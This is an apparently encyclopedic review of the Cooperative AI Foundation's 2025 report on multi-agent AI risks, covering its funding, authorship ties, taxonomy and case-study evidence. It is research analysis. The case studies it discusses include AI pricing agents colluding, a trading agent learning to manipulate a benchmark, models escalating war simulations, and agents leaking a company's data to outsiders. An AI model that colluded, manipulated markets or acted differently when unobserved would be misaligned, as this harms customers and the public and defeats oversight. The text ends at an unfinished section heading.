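# The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 Report "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI": Funding, Process, Findings and Influence

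## Who paid for the report and how it was written

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 96-page report on the dangers that arise when advanced AI systems interact. The foundation is a charity registered in England and Wales that funds research on cooperation among AI systems and between AI systems and people. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort the dangers into three kinds of failure and seven mechanisms that can cause them, and propose research that might reduce the dangers. They argue that making each AI system safe on its own is not enough, because two systems may each serve their owners faithfully and still end up in a damaging conflict if the owners want different things.

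A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text. Most current AI agents run on one. An AI agent is a system that pursues goals and takes actions with some autonomy. For example, it might trade shares or repair software without a person approving each step. Hammond and colleagues concede that the line between an agent and an ordinary AI system is not always clear. An agent's principal is the person, group or organisation it acts for. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact and adapt to one another. They may all have the same principal, as when a firm splits a large task among many agents, or each may have a different one, as in a market.

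### The money

The Cooperative AI Foundation began with a promise of $15 million. Its launch page named the donor as the Center on Emerging Risk Research (also written "Center for"), a Swiss nonprofit that described its purpose as research on improving the quality of life of future generations. A commentary in *Nature* announced the new charity on 4 May 2021. The foundation was registered as a charity on 12 December 2022, according to *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, its entry in the online charity directory OpenCharities.

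The donor has since changed its name twice, so it appears under different names in the records. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) lists a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures. The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) lists a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures. These are almost certainly the same commitment in two currencies, since £8.95 million was worth about $11.4 million at the end of 2023. The EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*, a reference entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, identifies the original Swiss donor as Macroscopic Ventures, and the foundation's website now attributes the $15 million to Macroscopic too. The accounts don't make clear whether the four-year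 commitment is part of the $15 million or additional to it.

The foundation had almost no other income. In 2023 the donor's instalment was £1,948,409 out of a total income of £1,970,726, or 99 per cent. In 2024 it was $3.0 million, again nearly all of the £2,368,177 the foundation received. So whatever the report cost, one donor paid for almost all of the foundation's share.

That donor had a declared interest in the subject. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists reducing existential risks from conflict among the donor's aims, and gives cooperative AI as an example of how to do it. The donor gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, and its past investments include two early funding rounds of the AI developer Anthropic. The donor, the foundation and the report therefore all started from the view that conflict and cooperation among AI systems deserve more attention than they get, though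 none of this is evidence that the donor shaped the text.

### What "commissioned" means here

The Cooperative AI Foundation produced the report itself rather than hiring somebody to write it. Hammond and colleagues state in an appendix that researchers at the foundation organised the work. In *New Report*, its announcement of 19 February 2025, the foundation describes the report as the work of its staff with co-authors from universities and industry. Lewis Hammond, the lead author, was the foundation's research director and, from late 2023, one of the two executives who ran it. No contract, call for proposals or separate budget for the report appears in the accounts, the list of grants or the announcement. Under the foundation's rules, the trustees decide on spending above £200,000 and the executives decide on smaller sums, so the project may not have needed a board vote.

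The report has no documented cost. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 accounts describe a "flagship report" on which staff had done much of the work, but they have no line item for it. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025), a summary of the foundation's activities to the end of 2024, gives no figure either.

The foundation's accounts give an upper limit on what it spent on its own labour for the report in 2023 and 2024. It paid £165,473 for staff in 2023 and £381,545 in 2024, plus £49,637 for consulting in 2024, about £597,000 in all. It had an average of five employees in the first year and six in the second. The report can have taken only a fraction of this money, which also paid the people who ran two summer schools, two research contests, the grant rounds and a new fellowship programme. The total also leaves out the hackathon, the final weeks before the 2025 launch and the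 time of the outside authors, which may well be the largest item for a text with 44 names on it. The accounts therefore do not show what a sponsor would have to pay to repeat the exercise.

### From first talks to publication

The work followed preliminary discussions in 2023 with members of the British government's AI safety taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. The foundation also advised the government on preparations for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted that November. Nothing suggests that the government commissioned or paid for the report. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, the regulator's summary of the accounts, shows no income from government grants or contracts for 2022, 2023 or 2024.

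The foundation then made an open call for evidence through a Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon, which it ran with Apart Research, an AI safety research group. In the 48-hour event, which ended on 1 October 2023, teams built demonstrations of things going wrong between AI systems. Some of the report's case studies came from these entries. According to Lausanne AI Alignment's *Multi-Agent Safety Hackathon Hub at EPFL*, the invitation to one of the local sites, participants were to look for "the most concerning failures" specific to systems of several AIs. Judges would score entries on how well they demonstrated a risk and on reproducibility and originality, and anyone whose entry made it into the report would become a co-author.

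This was a quick, cheap way to collect examples. Because it offered a prize for finding failures, the resulting demonstrations can show that a failure is possible but provide little evidence of how often it happens. The same invitation mentions "more than 35 co-authors" already on board, so the foundation had recruited most of the eventual 44 before the event began.

The report's argument was largely in place by the end of 2023. In a December talk with the same title as the report, Hammond (2023) presented the report's three kinds of failure and a list of eight contributing factors. Seven of the factors appear in the published report, one under a slightly different name. The eighth, problems with training data, is no longer listed separately, and the report treats undesirable habits learned from human data as part of another factor. Hammond expected to send out a draft for comment before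 Christmas, and he invited suggestions for multi-agent safety tests that the foundation wanted to propose to the British institute.

Publication then took another fourteen months. The foundation's accounts for 2023, which the trustees approved in June 2024, still list the launch among future plans, and the accounts for 2024 mark the report as "in progress". Hammond and colleagues presented earlier versions to audiences including the Machine Learning Society at the University of California, Berkeley, the Future of Life Institute, the London Initiative for Safe AI and a workshop on multi-agent security at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine learning conference. In 2024 the foundation submitted an abridged draft to the European Union's consultation on its AI code of practice. The report appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 19 February 2025. No source gives a reason for the delay, which left one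 of the new experiments dated because it relied on GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022.

### Who wrote what

The report lists its 44 authors in five groups, ordered by the approximate size of their contribution and alphabetically within each group: Hammond as lead author, six organisers, twelve major contributors, twelve minor contributors and thirteen advisors. An appendix briefly describes what each person did. Hammond led and edited the report, wrote or contributed to every section and helped to run the hackathon. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi and Alexander Meinke each contributed one case study, and Georgios Piliouras, an advisor, gave guidance on a single section.

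Each of the thirteen main sections has at least one named leader. The table lists these leaders, along with any foundation post or grant that predates the report's publication. A dash means that none appears in the author list, the accounts or the published list of grants.

| Section of the report | Led by | Earlier post or grant |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Jakob Foerster | £166,370 grant, with Schroeder de Witt |
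| Conflict | Jesse Clifton, Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo | Clifton: affiliated with the foundation |
| Collusion | Lewis Hammond | Research director |
| Information asymmetries | Michael Wellman | $347,424 grant, with a colleague |
| Network effects | Tomáš Gavenčiak | – |
| Selection pressures | The Anh Han (co-leader) | – |
| Destabilising dynamics | Wolfram Barfuss | €172,000 grant |
| Commitment and trust | Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld | – |
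| Emergent agency | Jan Kulveit | – |
| Multi-agent security | Christian Schroeder de Witt | £166,370 grant, with Foerster |
| Implications for safety | Akbir Khan | Affiliated with the foundation; £10,000 grant |
| Implications for governance | Alan Chan | – |
| Implications for ethics | Nisarg Shah | – |

Seven of the thirteen sections thus had a leader or co-leader whom the foundation had employed, hosted or funded. The organising group had even closer ties to the foundation. Of the seven people at the top of the author list, Hammond, Clifton and Chandler Smith gave it as an affiliation, and Khan did most of his work on the report while he was there.

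### Was it a mistake to write it in-house?

The foundation's position is a reason for worry because it funds research on cooperation among AI systems, which is meant to reduce the risks the report describes. "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" calls these risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". In its section on governance, it calls for more support for work on them and names the foundation among the funders of such work. In its accounts for 2023, the foundation wrote that the plan for the report was to "establish the relevance of multi-agent risks for those with broader concerns". The report was therefore meant to make a case for that relevance. An outside team with an open brief could have asked whether the risks deserve the attention, and might have concluded that some of them do not.

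The ties to individual authors go beyond the section leaders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* record that its first major grant, $500,000, went to Vincent Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, and that the foundation's own donor gave the lab another $3 million directly. Conitzer advised on the introduction and three other sections, including the one on commitment and trust, whose two leaders both worked on the report at Carnegie Mellon. In the same announcements, the foundation promised $200,000 to support Schroeder de Witt at Foerster's new laboratory in Oxford; its later list of grants records the grant as £166,370 to fund his post there. David Parkes of Harvard, another advisor, shared a grant of $140,000.

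Gillian Hadfield's position was different because she was one of the foundation's five founding trustees. She remained a trustee throughout the writing, and advised on the introduction and the sections about conflict, safety and governance. The author list gives her university but not her trusteeship. She became chair of the trustees on 15 May 2025, three months after publication. Trustees received no pay or expenses in 2023 or 2024, and the accounts for both years report no transactions between the charity and the people who control it or those close to them, so there is no sign that she gained financially. As a trustee, however, she was responsible for the charity's success, and the report was its flagship publication.

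Hammond's own role raises a harder problem, which appears only when the accounts are compared. A researcher who hopes for further funding has a reason to be gentle with a lead author who helps to decide on it. Under the foundation's published rules for 2023, its executives could approve grants of less than £200,000 themselves, and the grants to Barfuss, Khan and Parkes were below that limit. These exact rules may not have been in force when the foundation made each grant, and nothing suggests that anyone traded a grant for a favourable chapter.

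However, 33 of the 44 authors had no documented tie to the Cooperative AI Foundation before publication. The other 11 were staff, affiliates, grant holders and Hadfield. The true number with ties may be somewhat higher, because the accounts give only a total for PhD fellowships, with no names, and the foundation's website now lists Hughes, Leibo and Kate Larson as advisors without start dates. Even so, the authors without a known tie include researchers from Stanford, Toronto, Charles University in Prague and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The field is also small. Excluding everyone the foundation had funded would have ruled out Conitzer, Foerster and Wellman, and with them much of the expertise on game theory and multi-agent learning that the report needed.

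The published roles also help, because a reader who doubts a section can see who led it. The report discloses funding less consistently. Its acknowledgements mention the foundation's support for Schroeder de Witt but not its grants to six other authors, although the foundation's website listed all of those grants by December 2024.

Hammond and colleagues state on the first page that the contributions do not necessarily reflect the views of the foundation, its trustees or its funders. This disclaimer protects the foundation from being held to what the authors wrote, but it does not address whether the foundation influenced them, so it offers less assurance of independence than it appears to. The same note adds that authorship "does not entail endorsement of all claims in the report". That is reasonable with 44 authors, but it means the long author list is not evidence that all of them agree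 with any particular claim.

On balance, the choice looks defensible for most of the text and poor for a small part of it. Anyone can check the definitions, the sorting of risks and the experiments, whoever paid for them. But the foundation had a stake in the claims that the risks are understudied, that the need is urgent and that funders should do more, so readers have reason to want a second opinion on those. The three people thanked for comments on earlier drafts, David Norman, Marta Bieńkiewicz and Cecilia Tilli, were all on the foundation's staff. The foundation could have kept every author, printed the grants beside their names, and asked someone with no tie to it to review the few pages that make those claims.

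## How to classify a risk with the report's categories

Before sorting a risk into the report's categories, a reader has to check that it needs more than one AI agent, because Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. A chatbot that gives one patient wrong medical advice is out of scope. If other agents pick up the advice, reword it and pass it on to thousands of patients, the risk is in scope because the harm depends on the links between agents. The general problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI system act on the values and preferences of its principal, is also out of scope, because it arises even with one system.

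Two further questions decide the label. Ought the agents to cooperate or to compete? And are their goals identical, partly shared or wholly opposed?

| What people want from the agents | Identical goals | Partly shared goals | Wholly opposed goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Miscoordination | Conflict | Left out |
| Competition | Collusion | Collusion | Collusion |

Miscoordination means that agents with the same clear goal fail to act together to achieve it. Members of a team that wins or loses together have the same goal in this sense, but two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not.

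In a mixed-motive setting, agents' goals partly agree and partly diverge. An outcome in such a setting counts as conflict if it could be better for at least one agent without being worse for another. Economists say such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier.

In the report, collusion is unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This is broader than the usual meaning, which involves secrecy and often lawbreaking. Two pricing programs can collude in this sense even if nobody intended it and no law forbids it.

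The scheme has no category for agents whose interests are completely opposed, because such agents cannot fail to cooperate in any useful sense. If two agents divide ten units between them and care about nothing else, whatever one gains the other loses, so they cannot miss an outcome that both would have preferred. The omission covers fewer cases than it might seem to. If the agents fight over the ten units and destroy four, the total is no longer fixed, a peaceful split could leave both better off, and the case counts as a conflict. Hammond and colleagues also think that completely opposed interests are fairly rare in the real world.

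### Three small games

Suppose two self-driving cars approach each other on an unmarked road, and each must keep to its left or to its right. Each scores 1 if they make the same choice and 0 if they don't. Both conventions work equally well, so driving skill doesn't help a car choose. If both cars choose at random, they will make different choices half the time, which the report classifies as miscoordination.

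The cars can easily coordinate if they can communicate. One announces its side and the other follows, and neither has any reason to send a false signal. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating, except where there is too little time or communication requires too many resources. They don't expect the same improvement for conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse.

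Now suppose two agents with different principals face a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, they get 3 each. If both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two agents that reason this way end up with 1 each although both would have preferred 3, so mutual defection is a conflict.

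The same numbers can describe two shops that sell the same product. Cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other shop. The shops do best together when both cooperate and get 3 each, but their customers then pay higher prices.

| What the two agents do | Payoffs | If they ought to cooperate | If they are shops that ought to compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | Success | Collusion |
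| Only one defects | 5 and 0 | Not a conflict | Ordinary competition |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | Conflict | Ordinary competition |

The shops' payoffs are the same as those in the prisoner's dilemma. The labels differ because the result also affects customers, whose losses the payoffs leave out. Whether something counts as collusion therefore depends on whose wishes count. Competition law has largely settled this for price-fixing. It is harder to decide when, for example, two banks' agents share warnings about suspicious customers, which may stop fraud but may also shut honest people out of both banks. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls the difficulty of telling good cooperation from harmful collusion the "boundary problem" and lists it as an open challenge.

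### Is exploitation really not a conflict?

The definition does not cover the middle row of the table, although most people would call it a conflict because one agent has taken everything and the other has nothing. The outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, since any change that helps the loser leaves the winner worse off. Moving to 3 and 3, for example, would take 2 from the winner.

This definition of conflict is useful because it is based on waste, so nobody has to decide what a fair split would be or whether one agent's gain matters more than another's. It also covers most wars, even one-sided ones, because both sides would usually have done better with the same division of territory and no fighting. Finally, it identifies the cases in which the agents could all agree on something better, where mediation and binding agreements can help most.

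The definition fits poorly, though, with the report's own examples. Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion as forms of conflict. If a victim pays an extortionist at once, the extortionist gains what the victim loses, and nothing is wasted. The definition therefore doesn't count this as conflict, unless the resources used to prepare the threat are treated as waste.

The label also depends on what the agents can do. Suppose the payoffs are in money and the agents can pay each other. Instead of ending with 5 and 0, they could both cooperate, earn 3 each, and have the weaker agent pay the other 2.50. They would then have 5.50 and 0.50, which is better for both, so the 5 and 0 outcome counts as a conflict. It would not count as one if the agents couldn't pay each other.

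This is a weakness for anyone who uses the categories as a checklist, because the test can miss successful bullying. The report addresses part of the problem under another heading, "agentic inequality", which covers people with stronger agents taking advantage of people with weaker ones. The definition is also too broad. Almost every negotiation leaves some possible gains unrealized, so almost every mixed-motive outcome is a conflict to some degree, and the size of the loss matters more than the label.

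*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. It argues that only miscoordination is a "proper failure", because it is the only one of the three in which the agents miss their own objectives. It treats conflict and collusion as the expected behaviour of agents that maximise their own payoffs, and concludes that shared standards may fix miscoordination but only a change of incentives will fix the other two. The argument is right about collusion, since the two shops with high prices got what they wanted. It is only half right about conflict, because each defector made its best choice given what the other did but still finished with 1 when it could have had 3.

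### Which mechanisms are at work?

Two agents can end up with 1 each for many reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. The second part of the scheme therefore lists seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can produce a failure largely regardless of the agents' goals.

Information asymmetry means that some agents know things relevant to a joint decision that others do not. The seller of a used car knows its faults, but the buyer cannot rely on the seller to disclose them, so a good car may go unsold. Agents that bargain for people must similarly guess what the other side will accept, and sometimes both ask for too much and lose a deal that would have benefited them. More intelligent agents will not necessarily do better, because each still has a reason to withhold what it knows.

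The commitment and trust factor covers gains that agents miss because they cannot rely on each other's promises. An agent that could prove it will delete confidential data after a deal would remove one obstacle to cooperation. But the ability to make believable promises also makes threats more believable, which could help an extortionist.

Network effects arise when the pattern of connections between agents changes how the whole group behaves. For example, if thousands of agents run on the same model, a single flaw can make them all fail at once.

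Destabilising dynamics are the feedback loops and sudden shifts that can follow when agents keep adapting to each other. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until the price of a biology textbook reached $24 million. If one program always charges 0.99 times its rival's price and the rival always charges 1.25 times the first one's, each round multiplies both prices by about 1.24, and a $100 book costs more than $1 million after 44 rounds.

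Selection pressures determine which behaviours survive, both in training and later, when developers and users choose which agents to keep. An agent rewarded for beating its rivals, rather than just for doing well, may harm them, because a rival's loss then counts as a gain.

Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. For example, a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a social network that together shift users' political views, although each is instructed only to raise engagement or filter out unpopular posts. They call this factor the most speculative of the seven.

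Multi-agent security concerns the new methods and targets that attackers gain when large numbers of agents interact. For instance, an outsider may be able to get a company's private information through an agent that acts for the company, and damage to one agent can spread to the others it works with.

A single incident can involve several risk factors. For example, two towns' agents might draw water from the same reservoir during a drought. Neither agent knows how much the other town has stored, so each assumes the worst and takes extra. Each then reacts to the other's withdrawals by taking still more. A rationing deal would leave both towns better off, but neither can be sure the other would keep to it. Information asymmetry, destabilising dynamics and a lack of trust together cause this conflict. Possible remedies are public meter readings for the first, a cap on daily increases for the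 second and an enforceable contract for the third.

The textbook example shows why the scheme needs both failure modes and risk factors. Hammond and colleagues mention it under both collusion and feedback loops, but it is an odd case of collusion, since neither seller gained from a price that nobody would pay. None of the three failure modes fits it well. Hammond and colleagues note that some failures come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than the competent pursuit of their goals, and they cover these under the risk factors.

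### What the report concludes and recommends

The small games support the report's main conclusion that aligning each agent with its principal is not enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, both principals lose although their agents serve them faithfully, and the two cars can fail even with identical goals. Hammond and colleagues concede that cooperation between agents can do less for principals who are bitterly opposed.

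Tests of each system alone can miss harm that comes from a combination of systems, so Hammond and colleagues want developers to test systems together as well. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a later review of safety tests, supports this by treating collusion, cascading failures and leaks between agents as hazards that nobody can predict from tests of one agent. Joint testing will be hard to organise, because twenty systems make 190 possible pairs and many more groups of three, and rival companies may not want to share unreleased products. The report suggests that governments could broker such tests.

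Liability and accountability also become harder to assign. If an agent causes harm that neither its developer nor its user intended or could reasonably have expected, perhaps nobody is liable. When several agents contribute, a court must also divide responsibility among the people behind them. Existing law partly addresses this second problem through joint and several liability, which lets a victim claim the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. But a court must first establish who those parties are.

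The recommendations fall into three groups: evaluation, mitigation and collaboration. One evaluation proposal is to give an agent a chance to betray another when it has reason to think nobody is watching. Mitigation proposals include automatic pauses, like those that stop trading on a stock exchange when prices move too sharply, and a return to earlier strategies when a system's behaviour crosses a set threshold. Either measure would have stopped the textbook's price well before it reached $24 million.

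On collaboration, the report recommends that AI researchers learn from people who already regulate interacting systems, above all in finance. But it contradicts itself on one idea from that field, changing the tick size, which is the smallest step by which a price can change. The section on collusion cites a study as showing that a larger tick size can obstruct collusion, while the section on governance cites the same study for the idea that a smaller one may reduce the incentive to collude. A regulator would need to check the study before acting on this advice.

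### Where the categories fall short

Hammond and colleagues say that the seven factors overlap and that the list is incomplete. The overlap does little harm when the aim is to find causes, as with the reservoir. It would matter more for counting incidents by type, because two careful people could classify the same event differently. Miscoordination and conflict also differ by degree. If one of the two cars slightly prefers the left, their goals are no longer identical, but Hammond and colleagues would still call this miscoordination, because both cars would lose far more in a crash than either could gain by getting its way.

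"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" acknowledges that it almost entirely neglects the benefits of multi-agent systems, which might be more robust than a single system and spread the gains from AI more widely. The categories can therefore help a company list what might go wrong if it replaces one large system with fifty small ones, but they can't help it decide whether to make the change.

The report and two other taxonomies classify even simple cases differently, and comparing them shows what the report gains and loses by sorting failures according to goals. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018), which the report calls the most similar to its own taxonomy, starts from over-optimisation, where an agent pursues a measurable stand-in for its real goal so hard that the stand-in no longer tracks the goal. Its five failure modes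 are accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial optimisation, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) builds on the report and sorts risks by scale. Micro-level risks arise between roughly two and five agents, meso-level risks among dozens or hundreds, and macro-level risks across a whole system.

| Case | Hammond and colleagues | Manheim | Bisconti and colleagues |
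|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing fleets empty a shared sea | Conflict | Accidental steering | Miscoordination |
| Two shops keep prices high | Collusion | Not on the list | Collusion |
| An agent exploits another that misjudged it | Not a conflict | Adversarial optimisation | No clear place |

Manheim counts a case as a failure when other agents' actions lead an agent to harm its own results. This includes the victim of exploitation, whom the report's definition of conflict misses, but excludes successful collusion, in which the agents do well and outsiders are harmed. Hammond and colleagues object that over-optimisation cannot neatly explain every risk factor. The two shops support this objection, since high prices can be exactly what their owners wanted. Someone who worries about customers will find the report more useful, while someone who wants to protect their own agent from others may prefer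 Manheim.

Sorting by scale has a practical advantage, because an observer can measure how a problem spreads without knowing what any agent wants. Bisconti and colleagues, for example, propose measuring how long an error takes to reach half the agents in a network. But some risks fit their categories poorly. They list collusion only at the macro level, although two shops can collude. They include sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, at the micro level, although a single chatbot can do this with a single user. Such a case would fail the report's test for scope, and it fits poorly with their own definition, which covers only risks that tests of single models cannot reveal.

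The different uses of "miscoordination" have already caused confusion. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a language model a shared energy reserve that refilled itself. Each agent was told to keep its own electricity supply running, and the agents could not communicate. With each of the three models tested, the agents kept the reserve healthy when total demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, they drained the reserve below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, which reduced their own later supply.

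The researchers call this a coordination failure and note that recent taxonomies class the pattern as miscoordination. By the report's definitions it is a conflict, because each agent cared about its own supply, and Hammond and colleagues name the depletion of a shared natural resource as an example. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they valued each round's supply at 95 per cent of the previous round's. The agents seem to have failed more because they were short-sighted than because they were selfish. The conflict label could therefore mislead too, because someone who reads it will probably turn to incentives and penalties when agents that plan further ahead might be enough.

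The report's categories help least when one organisation owns all the agents. The agents are then supposed to share the same goals, so most failures are classed as miscoordination, which is little help in deciding what to fix. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), written for that situation, has a more useful list of six failure modes. For example, it separates communication breakdowns from a tendency to conform and from reliance on a single model. It also shows which kinds of deployment are most exposed to each failure mode.

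## How strong the evidence behind the categories is

Hammond and colleagues illustrate their categories with 13 case studies. Two retell historical events, eight summarise published research, and three describe the authors' own experiments. Historical events show real failures outside a laboratory, but usually without advanced AI. Published research deals with AI systems more directly, though mostly in simulations. The authors ran new experiments only where they found neither a suitable event nor an earlier result, so these experiments cover the points with the least existing evidence.

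All the language models in the case studies are now several generations old, so current models may do much better or worse on the same tests.

### The new experiments

In the driving experiment, which concerns miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues gave one copy of GPT-3.5 extra training on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy extra training on Indian rules, under which cars move left. In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described the scene in words, and each driving model chose a move, such as changing lane or keeping its speed. The models blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies of GPT-3.5 without the extra training did so in 2 of 40.

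The difference is far too large to be chance, but the researchers created the conflict by training the models on opposite driving rules. The 77.5 per cent failure rate therefore mostly measures how well the models learned those rules. It does not estimate how often self-driving cars will fail to coordinate, since a car sold in India would normally follow Indian rules. The experiment does show that two models can each follow their own rules correctly and still fail to coordinate.

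The news experiment on network effects measured how much information is lost as a text passes from one AI system to the next. The researchers took 100 BuzzFeed articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, for example for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite.

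If a constant share *r* of the correct answers survives each rewrite, then 0.96 × *r*⁸ = 0.60, and *r* is about 0.94. Each rewrite therefore removed about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers. At that rate, about half of the original correct answers would be lost after 12 rewrites.

The title of this case study mentions "falsities and bias", which is more than the test shows. A question counts as lost whether the new text gets the fact wrong or leaves it out, and a short, funny version for teenagers will naturally leave things out. The researchers asked for changes of style, so any human editor given the same instructions may have caused some of the same loss. One system that rewrote its own text eight times would probably lose as much, so it is also doubtful that the result depends on having several agents.

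The remaining new experiment concerns models that grade the work of other models, and it suggests that such graders can be unreliable.

### The published research

The case study closest to everyday life is about collusion. From 2017 many German petrol stations adopted software that sets prices based on factors such as past prices, competitors and the weather. Hammond and colleagues report that a 2020 study by Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets. The margin is what a station keeps above the regional wholesale price, so the percentage increase in pump prices is smaller. If a station keeps 8 cents of a €1.40 litre, a 28 per cent rise in its margin adds about 2 cents to the price.

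This evidence is some of the best in the report because it comes from a real market. But higher margins alone don't prove collusion, because software could also raise profits by predicting demand better. Stations with no competitor nearby provide a useful check, since they have nobody to collude with. If their margins rose just as much, collusion would be a poor explanation. Hammond and colleagues leave this comparison out of their summary, so anyone who wants to rely on the figures would need to look for it in the original study.

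The case study on shared resources uses GovSim, a simulation of groups that live off a common resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, by Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), five copies of a language model share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see each other's catches and can discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons remain.

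The agents can safely catch 10 tons each, because the remaining 50 tons double to 100. If each catches 12 tons instead, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The same catch in the second month leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two mathematically equivalent scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river, running each model five times per scenario. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, or 53.3 per cent. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs and GPT-4-turbo in 6, while most models never did. Hammond and colleagues give the figure as 54 per cent and apply it to "the most advanced" models in general, although only GPT-4o came close to it.

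Piatti and colleagues trace most of these failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches, so it is less clear that selfishness is the cause. When the researchers told the agents what would happen if everyone took more than the safe amount, the resource lasted much longer. Poor foresight therefore explains part of what Hammond and colleagues present as a clash between individual and collective interests, as it did with the shared energy reserve in the previous section.

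A replication supports the main finding but shows that survival rates depend heavily on how the problem is described. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fish stock for 12 months in every run, while the smaller models' stocks collapsed within about two months. The researchers then kept the mathematics but changed the story, so that the agents shared a house and had to remove rubbish before the house became unliveable. Of the eleven models tested on both versions, three succeeded in every run with the fish and eight with the rubbish. A survival rate from one scenario is therefore a poor measure of how cooperative a model is.

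Curvo and colleagues also put strong and weak models in the same group.

| Five agents sharing the lake | Average survival (maximum 12 months) |
|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3 and 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3 and 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3 and 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1 |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 1 |
| 5 GPT-4-turbo | 12 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo and 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 |

The weaker agents caught less once the others had explained the danger, but the agents cannot talk until after the first catch, and by then the damage was often too great. When GPT-4-turbo played only with copies of itself, the fishery survived every run. With a single weaker partner, it collapsed in less than four months on average. Each row is based on only a few runs, but these results are still stronger evidence for the report's advice to test different systems together than the original GovSim results,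 which come from groups of identical agents.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends GovSim to agents that govern themselves. It also cites other recent work on elected leaders, sanctions and reputation.

The case study on selection pressures examines whether cooperation spreads when successful agents pass on their strategies. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) give twelve agents 10 units each and pair them at random. One agent in each pair, the donor, can give units to the other, which receives double the amount. If the donor gives 5 units, it keeps 5 and the recipient has 20, so their total rises from 20 to 25. No two agents meet twice, so agents can benefit from generosity only through reputation, and donors therefore receive information about the recipient's past behavior. After 12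 rounds, the richer half survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The process runs for ten generations.

Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up with much more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. Hammond and colleagues instead rank Gemini last, giving cooperation rates of 80 to 90 per cent for Claude, about 70 per cent and falling for GPT-4, and often below 60 per cent for Gemini.

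Those percentages are probably wrong. The graph beside them plots the agents' average resources, not how often they cooperated. Only gifts add to the total in this game, so groups that give more should generally end up richer, and Gemini should come out ahead of GPT-4o on both measures. The original ranking is a better guide than the percentages. The case study's title, "Cooperation Fails to Culturally Evolve among LLM Agents", is also too broad, because the Claude groups did learn to cooperate.

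The experiment still supports the broader claim that some models cooperate better than others under the same pressures. But Vallinder and Hughes also found that results varied between runs of the same model, depending on the strategies the agents happened to start with, so the model alone does not determine how a group behaves.

Two more simulations in the report deal with war and finance. Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight countries, and all five models they tested showed some escalation even from a neutral start. Shearer and colleagues trained a trading agent to maximise profit, and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. These results are more informative than the driving experiment in one respect, because the agents arrived at the harmful behaviour themselves. It is unclear how closely either simulation resembles a real crisis or market.

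### Historical events and a missing case

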